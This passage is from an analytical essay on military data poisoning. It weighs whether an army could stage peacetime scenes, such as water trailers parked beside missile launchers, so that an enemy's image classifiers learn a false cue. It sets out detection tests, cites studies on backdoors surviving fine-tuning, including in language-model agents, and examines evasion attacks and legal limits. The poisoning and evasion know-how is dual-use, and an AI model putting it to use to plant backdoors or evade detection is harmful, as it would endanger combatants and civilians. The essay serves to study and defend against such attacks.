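Tests that alter the pictures are better suited to detecting a clue like the trailer. In a background-only control, engineers blank out the launcher in every picture and train a second network on what is left. A network that used only the presence or absence of a trailer could assign "launcher" a probability of 48% when a trailer was present, against 1% for the average picture. A high score from the second network would indicate that the surroundings can predict whether a picture contained a launcher.

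A background-only control would not lead engineers to the trailer, because the five yards could produce a high score without it, as bare ground did in Shaya's MSTAR tests. For a target-only control, engineers keep the vehicle and blank out its surroundings. Comparing both controls with the ordinary network takes two extra training runs, and Shaya recommends reporting the results beside any accuracy figure.

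Erasing one object at a time gives a more precise answer. Engineers could paint tarmac over the trailer in a test picture and run the existing model again. If the probability falls from 99.5% to 17%, the model depends on the trailer. They should also paint over an equally large piece of empty yard to check whether the model is reacting to the editing itself. Replacing the whole background, as Geng and colleagues did with MSTAR, tests every object at once but doesn't show which one affected the result.

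All of these tests depend on where the engineers draw the boundary of the vehicle. If the planted cue were a red star on the launcher's door, a target-only control would keep the star and treat it as part of the launcher. A trailer parked against the launcher would also stay inside most rectangular masks. The cue could even be the direction the launcher faces. If crews always parked facing north in peacetime, that would change the launcher's radar image without adding anything to the background that an engineer could remove.

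### Splitting tests by garrison and date

Shaya avoided re-splitting his radar images at random, because nearly identical views of one vehicle would have ended up in both the training and test sets. A stricter method is to split by site, so that engineers train on four garrisons and test on the fifth.

Testing a model at sites left out of its training data is a good way to find cues that belong to one place. When Shaya removed the vehicles from ATRNet-STAR images and trained a network on the backgrounds from two kinds of scene, the network identified 75.6% of vehicles in new pictures of those scenes but only 6.9% in other scenes. A model that had learned to recognize launchers by the gravel at four garrisons would probably fail in the same way at a fifth with concrete.

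A model that had learned to recognize the trailer instead of the launcher would pass a test on pictures from the fifth garrison, because the army gave every garrison the same order. Ninety of the hundred pictures from that garrison would show a trailer, the same share as in a random sample. Splitting the data by site could even mislead the engineers, who would see the model succeed in an unfamiliar yard and conclude that it had learned to recognize the launcher.

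A split by date works better if the collection reaches back far enough. If the trailers arrived in 2024, engineers could train the model on later pictures and test it on earlier ones, where it would miss many of the launchers. They would have to rule out other causes, such as new paint or a better satellite, but they would know when something had changed. If the trailers had been there since the launcher entered service, there would be no earlier pictures to test on.

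Provenance records can't establish that a scene is genuine, but engineers need a reliable site and date for every picture to split the data by place and time. They can use the same records to withdraw all pictures from a suspect garrison. NSA and its partners treat missing metadata as a security risk in itself.

### Comparing sensors and models

Engineers can also train one model on daylight photographs and another on radar images, run both on images of the same yard taken on the same day, and investigate where they disagree. This could expose a painted star, which radar barely registers. However, if both models had learned to identify launchers by the accompanying trailer, both would miss launchers without one, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

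The models also often disagree about scenes that nobody staged. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of pictures, or 1,800 out of 10,000. An analyst would need a way to choose which of these to examine. No published study appears to measure how well this comparison detects staged scenes.

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a similar comparison between models trained on different datasets or subsets, because a model trained on a poisoned subset may give noticeably different results. This works when the poison is confined to one subset. If the engineers trained a separate model on data from each of the five garrisons, all five models would have learned from launchers with trailers, so comparing them would not reveal the poisoning.

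Some methods that train on subsets of the data come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers divide the data into 50 parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. One poisoned picture can affect only one model, so if all 50 vote for "launcher", changing 24 or fewer training pictures cannot overturn the result. The staging side influenced 450 pictures, far more than this guarantee covers. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such guarantees cover only a limited number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay competitively accurate.

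### The best case for the defender

A planted cue has to be regular for a model to learn it, and that regularity can help the collecting side find it. The army could make the trailer less conspicuous by using it less often, but according to the earlier calculation, leaving it behind would then no longer hide launchers. NIST describes a similar trade-off in backdoor poisoning between the attack's success and keeping the poisoned samples hard to detect.

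Finding the trailer need not take sophisticated software. Someone could list every object in the 500 launcher pictures and in 500 others chosen at random, and would find about 450 trailers in the first set and about five in the second. This would take a small team perhaps a few weeks of dull work and cost far less than fielding a model that fails.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), in its strictest definition, calls a backdoor undetectable only if no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. The paper suggests that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not meet this standard, because filters such as spectral signatures can detect them.

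The collecting side can also look for exceptions by photographing exercises, road marches and launchers sold abroad, or by sending drones at irregular hours. Exceptions are especially valuable for testing, because ten pictures of lone launchers were enough to tell the two models apart, while repairing the model would take hundreds of new ones. A force that can't gather enough pictures to repair its model may still be able to find out that it needs repair. Even without new pictures, engineers can erase trailers from the ones they have.

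This case is weaker when the army wants to create false launchers. In the earlier calculation, an object in only five launcher pictures could have a large effect if it was equally rare elsewhere. A list of every object in the launcher pictures would include many that appear five times, most of them meaningless.

### Innocent regularities

The staging side's best answer is that real garrisons also contain many objects that regularly appear with launchers. The list that reveals the trailer would probably also include floodlights, a particular kind of fence, fuel trucks, camouflage frames and the radar vehicle that guides the missiles, since each may appear in most launcher pictures and few others.

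Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They created a backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained model became more likely to label other things "cat" when they had a hat. A collection of real photographs in which many cats wore hats could have the same effect. They also point to cues that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection, label it "tennis ball", and other researchers found that antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer".

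This also limits the theoretical argument for detection, which compares a backdoored model with one trained honestly on the same kind of data. With staging, the collecting side's engineers did train honestly, and honest training on these pictures produces a model that relies on the trailer. The comparison would need a model trained on pictures without the staging, and no such pictures exist.

More pictures of the same kind won't reveal intent either. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the trailers are a deception, and expects to see a trailer in 90% of the pictures whether crews need water or have been ordered to deceive. The estimate should then stay at 5% after 500 pictures or 5,000. The analyst needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. If trailers appeared beside 90% of launchers during satellite passes but only a third of launchers in unannounced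 drone footage, the analyst should become more suspicious, though the difference might also arise because the satellites pass at midday, when crews want water.

Engineers can run the erasure test on every item in the list without knowing the intent, and 30 tests would take little effort. Deciding what to do with the results is harder. If they train the model to ignore everything around the launcher, they lose cues that would still work in war. Suppose the radar vehicle is as strongly associated with the launcher as the trailer is, and the launcher can't fire without the radar vehicle. For a hazy shape whose appearance favours "launcher" by only 5 to 1, ignoring the radar vehicle lowers the probability that the shape is a launcher from 82% to 5%.

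To decide which cues to keep, the engineers have to predict which ones will still accompany the launcher in wartime. Someone who knows the weapon can say that it needs its radar and could manage without a water trailer. Many cases are less clear, such as a generator that crews usually park nearby or a command truck that could operate from a kilometre away. The engineers can't settle those cases from the pictures, which show only what the army did in peacetime.

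## The case that staging is a practical weapon, premise by premise

An army that hopes to profit from those unclear cases needs several things to go right. The argument that staging is a practical weapon has six premises:

1. The collecting side's sensors record the staged scenes.
2. The recordings enter a training set.
3. A model trained on them learns the planted association.
4. The collecting side's checks miss it.
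5. The model in service still has the association when war comes.
6. The staging side can then exploit it.

If any one of these is false, the staging achieves nothing.

### From the garrison yard to a trained model

Recording is probably the easiest step. Satellites photograph known garrisons repeatedly, and over a year some passes will catch the launcher in the open under a clear sky. But to hide launchers, the army needs the trailer in nearly all of the pictures, and a single unstaged road march could supply dozens of pictures without a trailer.

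The premise that the pictures enter a training set is harder to assess. Kwik, a researcher in international law, notes that developers can find plenty of labelled pictures of dogs but few of infantry fighting vehicles, so a force has good reason to use its peacetime pictures. But Maven's and Ukraine's collections come from active wars, and a force could also train on computer-generated pictures of launchers, which would show no trailers beside them unless someone added them.

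The billboard experiment and the radar tests on bare ground make it plausible that a network would learn to use the trailer as a sign of a launcher. Neither tested whether the network would then miss a launcher without a trailer, and no published experiment appears to have tested this with military vehicles.

A random test set full of trailers would hide the fault, and many developers don't look much further. Kwik cites an industry survey in which many organisations skipped extra security testing because they assumed that available datasets were safe. He also points out that a legal review might not help. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to review new weapons, and a state could do so in good faith and still approve a poisoned system. But a small team could find the trailer in a few weeks by listing the objects in the launcher pictures. Whether the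 checks miss it therefore depends more on whether anyone uses the available methods than on the methods themselves.

### Whether the association lasts until the war

Years may pass between the staging and a war, and engineers will retrain the model in the meantime. Research is mixed on whether backdoors survive retraining. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in language-model agents, which carry out tasks with websites and other software, survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor in an image network, though attackers have designed some to survive it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that fine-tuning models that control robots largely erased some backdoors and left others working.

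In that research, an attacker hands over a compromised model and the user retrains it on clean data. A staging side never touches the model, so it can't design the flaw to survive retraining. But the collecting side has no clean data to retrain on. If its engineers train a new network on the same archive, that network can learn the trailer again. If they add this year's garrison pictures, those contain trailers too. Peacetime retraining could therefore strengthen the association, as long as the crews keep up the habit.

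New sensors are a bigger threat to the scheme. A force that switches from daylight photographs to thermal images has to build a new collection, and the crews have to keep staging long enough to fill that one too. An empty trailer that has cooled to ground temperature might hardly show in a thermal image at night. A sharper camera would also make the missile tubes easier to recognise, so a missing trailer would matter less. The staging side may never find out that the enemy has changed its sensors.

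Once war begins, the collecting side starts to get pictures of launchers without trailers, and retraining on them counteracts the staging. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar in a RAND study. They trained a detector on radar images of military vehicles pasted into larger scenes, then added to the centre of each vehicle the simulated echo of a corner reflector, a metal shape that sends radar pulses straight back. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and identifying them correctly, fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained it on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56.

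They knew about the reflectors because they had put them there. A force whose model misses launchers must first notice the misses, then find enough of the missed launchers by other means to retrain the model. In the launcher example, it would need about 195 new pictures of lone launchers to raise the model's probability from 17% to 50%. Collecting them would take nearly three weeks at ten confirmed pictures a day. If the engineers counted each new picture five times, they would need only 39, which would take about four days to collect.

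The staging side should therefore expect the benefit to last days or weeks, not the whole war. That could still matter a great deal, because in a campaign like the Maven-assisted strikes on Iran, a launcher that stays hidden for the first four days may survive the heaviest strikes.

### Exploiting a model that the staging side has never seen

The crews can hide launchers just by leaving the trailers behind, without knowing how the enemy's model works or even that it exists. That lack of knowledge is a much bigger problem for a commander who wants to make plans that rely on the model failing.

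Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's lack of knowledge weakens evasion attacks. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 73% of pictures correctly. Then they attacked it, varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
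| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

One attacker knew neither, so he trained a substitute network on his own data and prepared his attack against that. His attack worked nearly as well as the one prepared with complete knowledge. A staging side could also train a substitute, and is unusually well placed to do so because it owns the launchers and can photograph the same yards the enemy does.

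This is the best support for the idea that an attacker can manage without knowing the enemy's model, but it is limited. Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary from case to case, and suspected that the substitute did well partly because the images in CIFAR-10 are so uniform. Even if a substitute learned the trailer, the enemy's network might not have. In the sunglasses experiment, unedited pictures that fooled one network often failed on another. A substitute also wouldn't reveal the enemy's detection threshold, and a detector that reports everything above 10% will still report a launcher that scores 17%.

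The staging side also gets almost no feedback. Kwik notes that an army using a countermeasure often can't see the enemy system's output. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, gives the example of soldiers whose sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. The soldiers' own technicians would know that the tank held its fire, but not why. An army that stages scenes in peacetime can't observe even that, because the enemy isn't shooting at its launchers yet.

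War would bring some evidence, but it would be hard to interpret. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30% chance that the enemy's model depends on the trailer. On the first day, ten launchers move without trailers. Each has a 20% chance of coming under attack if the model recognises it, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If none of the ten comes under attack, his estimate should rise only to 58%, because cloud, luck or the enemy's other priorities could easily explain the lack of attacks.

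A commander loses little by removing the trailer if he still uses camouflage nets, even if the enemy's model never learned to associate the trailer with launchers. But if he leaves the nets off because he trusts the missing trailer to hide the launchers, he could lose them.

### Multiplying the premises

If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.9, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If each has a probability of 0.7, the chance falls to about 0.12, so someone who finds every premise fairly likely should still expect the scheme to fail nearly nine times out of ten.

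These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured any of the six probabilities. The premises also aren't independent, and their dependence can raise or lower the result. A cue that appears often enough for a network to learn it is also easier for an inspector to notice. Suppose the checks miss 70% of planted cues in general but only 50% of those that a network has learned. With the other five probabilities at 0.7, the combined probability falls from 12% to about 8%.

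Carelessness has the opposite effect, because a force that doesn't look for varied pictures probably doesn't test thoroughly or retrain often either. Suppose half of all forces are careless, and for them three premises each have a probability of 0.9: the model learns the cue, the checks miss it, and the association lasts. For the careful half, each probability is 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the chance that all three premises hold is now about 0.43 instead of 0.34, and the chance that all six hold rises to about 15%.

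The number of premises is somewhat arbitrary too. Splitting each one in two and giving all twelve a probability of 0.9 would produce a total of 0.28, although the scheme would be the same. Looking for the weakest premise is more reliable, because the total can't be higher than that premise's probability. If there is only a 20% chance that the enemy trains on garrison pictures, the scheme has at most a 20% chance of working, however convincing the rest of the argument is.

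### A cheap measure with a small chance

An advocate can accept the 12% and still recommend staging, since the army already owns the trailers. Conti made a broader version of this argument in his Lieber Institute article, writing that data poisoning costs relatively little but is expensive for the enemy to detect and repair.

The reply is sound, but it leaves out the harm that staging could do to the army that runs it. Suppose that keeping the trailers in place costs the equivalent of $1 million, and that success would save launchers worth $20 million. At a 12% chance of success, the expected saving is $2.4 million, well above the cost. But if there is also a 10% chance that the scheme does the army $20 million worth of harm, the expected cost rises to $3 million, and the army is better off not trying. Whether staging is worthwhile therefore depends at least as much on the risk of harm as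 on the price of the trailers.

Conti also described a benefit that doesn't require the poisoning to work. An enemy that distrusts its targeting models may hesitate or return to slower human analysis. But the enemy has to suspect something before it loses trust, and once it suspects staging, it has a reason to examine the launcher pictures. Planting a hidden flaw in the enemy's model and making the enemy distrust that model therefore tend to conflict.

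### RAND's Jeep

An army could also wait for the war and deceive the finished model then. Zhang and colleagues studied how feasible this is, using a scenario in which American forces use cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. They considered only attempts to hide the vehicle and left decoys for later work.

For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep, designed to defeat three detectors whose workings they knew completely. When they added the patches to images digitally, the detectors found almost nothing. The printed patches worked only at low altitude, because above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch meant to work from realistic distances might have to be at least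 as large as a football field.

They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that hid the vehicle in 99% of video frames would still leave it exposed about once every 3.3 seconds if the errors were independent. They concluded that AI-specific attacks for hiding objects were less of a risk than academic papers implied, and that cheaper conventional methods often worked better. In their audio tests, for example, a software system recognised Mandarin speakers 82% of the time. A carefully calculated distortion lowered this to 70%, while simply reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%.

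In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf got a much stronger result with a purely digital attack. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, they laid a faint pattern over video frames of military and civilian vehicles. A pattern prepared using vehicles 1,500 metres away cut the detector's mean average precision at other distances by a median of more than 95%. A pattern prepared on two vehicles did equally well on the other seven. But their attacker needed the complete model and access to the camera's output, which they considered generally unlikely in a military system. The two studies don't conflict, because a pattern that works when added digitally can be useless when a camera has to photograph it from far away.

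The RAND study doesn't settle whether staging works, because it didn't test poisoning. Its patches failed because their fine detail disappeared with distance, whereas a trailer stays visible from much further away. The calculation about video frames also applies poorly to staging. If a detector misses a launcher because the trailer is absent, the trailer is absent from every frame, so the errors are far from independent.

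Some of the study's other points do apply to staging. Zhang and colleagues recommended combining sensors, and a trailer parked beside a launcher would not affect a system that finds the launcher by its radio traffic. They also warned against settling disagreements between sensors by simple majority vote. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser sensor struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and two of its three sensor systems had failed to detect her correctly. A trailer that appears in both photographs and radar images could likewise make two models fail together. In the RAND scenario, people reviewed only the objects the system reported, so nobody would have looked at a launcher it missed.

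### Strom's factor of 165

In Strom's toy comparison, the poisoning change was on average 164.9 times as large as the evasion change, with a standard deviation of 29.9.

Simple arithmetic explains why the ratio is so large. If a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages of two groups, each with 80 training points, an attacker can get his target across the boundary by moving the target a distance d (evasion) or by moving the boundary the same distance (poisoning). To move the boundary by d, he has to move one group's average by 2d. If he can alter only one of that group's 80 points, he has to move that point by 160d. This is only a rough model of Strom's result, because Strom's classifier also took account of how spread out the points were.

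The figure has little bearing on staging, because most of the attacker's disadvantage came from allowing him a single poisoned point. If he controlled 72 of the 80 points, or 90% of them, as the launcher's owner does, he would need to move each one by only about 2.2d.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of military effort. Strom himself noted that armies usually deceive with large, obvious changes, such as covering a tank in foliage. Parking a trailer beside a launcher changes thousands of pixel values but takes only a few minutes.

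He also observed that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data did considerably worse than one who had the data itself, and that small approximations in the calculation changed the results in unexpected ways. This counts against staging, because an army knows roughly what its enemy photographs but not which pictures the enemy kept.

### Combining a missing trailer with a net

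Comparing the two methods as rivals is slightly misleading, because an army can use both. Suppose a camouflage net weakens the evidence from the vehicle's appearance from 10,000 to 1 to 200 to 1. By the earlier Bayes calculation, a launcher without a trailer then gets these probabilities:

| | Model ignores trailers | Model depends on trailers |
|---|---|---|
| No net | 99% | 91% |
| Net | 67% | 17% |

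If the enemy's detector reports anything above 50%, the net and the missing trailer together hide the launcher, but neither does alone. This is probably the most favourable way to present staging, as a small addition to ordinary camouflage that might occasionally prevent detection, though the army still has to buy the nets.

### What the staging side pays

If the staging works, the trailers make launchers easier to find until the army removes the trailers. If the enemy strikes first, while the launchers are still in their garrisons, the staging will have helped it choose targets.

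Keeping up the habit takes discipline across many units for years. The purpose also has to stay secret, and each person who knows it adds risk. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by 20 people has about a 61% chance of lasting five years, and one shared by 200 has less than a 1% chance. The army could give its crews an innocent reason for the trailers, but crews who believe the trailers are there for water will want to take them to war. A defector who explained the order would save the enemy most of the work of finding the cue. Axelrod's timing model also applies, since a secret that may leak loses value while its owner waits.

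Staging could also mislead the army's own models. An army that trains drones to tell its own vehicles from the enemy's will probably use pictures of its garrisons. Its drones may then fail to recognise a friendly launcher that has left its trailer behind, when a mistake could lead to an attack on it. The army could collect separate pictures for its own models, but then more engineers would have to know why. Allies who train their models on its pictures would have the same problem.

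Civilians could suffer even if the army never moves the planted cue. Farmers and fire services use water trailers, and a model that associates trailers with launchers may misclassify an ordinary lorry parked next to one as a launcher. The enemy will search for launchers mostly in the staging side's own country, so many of the people at risk would be that side's citizens. If the army parks trailers beside lorries to draw fire, the risk to anyone nearby is greater.

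### Perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other but forbids perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by leading him to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to be wounded in order to shoot is an example. The same article permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys.

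Kwik considers countermeasures against AI generally lawful as ruses, as long as they break no other rule. Leaving a trailer behind seems to qualify easily. The launcher displays no protective emblem and isn't disguised as civilian, and anyone who looked at the picture would see a launcher.

The answer is less clear if the planted association makes the model give a launcher a protected label, such as "ambulance". One could argue that this isn't perfidy, because Article 37 refers to an adversary's belief and software has no beliefs. The counterargument is that the deception exploits legal protection in the same way, and may endanger real ambulances if the enemy stops trusting the label. The Lieber Institute article on countermeasures leaves the question open and asks whether the answer would change if a human commander relied on the model's output.

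Kwik distinguishes making soldiers invisible to a system, which resembles camouflage, from making the system label them as civilians. That distinction is hard to apply when an army intends only to make the enemy's model miss its launchers, because the army can't control which label the model assigns them instead and may never learn whether that label was "truck" or "ambulance".

### Distinction, and who counts as the attacker

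The principle of distinction requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. Suppose the staging side parks trailers beside civilian lorries, and the enemy's missiles destroy the lorries. Lawyers would have to decide whether the attack was carried out by the enemy, which fired the missiles, or by the staging side, which arranged the mistake.

In the Lieber Institute article, Kwik imagines an army that hands out toy turtles with a pattern that makes the enemy's sentry guns misidentify them as rifles. The guns kill dozens of villagers. He concludes that because the army wanted civilian deaths, handing out the turtles was itself an attack, and an unlawful one. By the same reasoning, an army that used trailers to get civilians killed would be the attacker even though it did not fire on them.

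Other sources support a narrower view. The Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that a group of experts published in 2020, covers interference with an enemy's weapon. By Kwik's account, it makes the interfering party responsible if that party chooses the weapon's new target or intends the weapon to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If indiscriminate fire is merely foreseeable, the party may breach its duties of care, but the main responsibilities of an attacker seem to stay with the weapon's owner. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* suggests that deflecting a weapon without aiming it at something else may be hard to describe as an attack, which would leave the violence attributable to the state that fired.

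Kwik's example of this less deliberate kind of harm is from the Second World War, when false British reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets and did not want the houses destroyed. An army that scatters trailers around the countryside to waste the enemy's missiles would be in a similar position.

Even if staging isn't an attack, the staging side must take constant care to spare civilians. But it wouldn't have to follow the rule of proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Kwik adds that the side that fires must in any case take precautions and watch for faults in its systems, and that it can't excuse a careless strike by blaming the other side's deception.

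The army plants the cue in peacetime, when most of these rules don't yet apply. Conti proposed in his Lieber Institute article that planners follow distinction and proportionality anyway, as a matter of policy, and design poisoned models to fail only in clearly defined military situations. Someone who edits the training data may have some control over when the model fails, but an army that parks trailers beside its launchers has very little, because it can't choose what else the model will learn from them.
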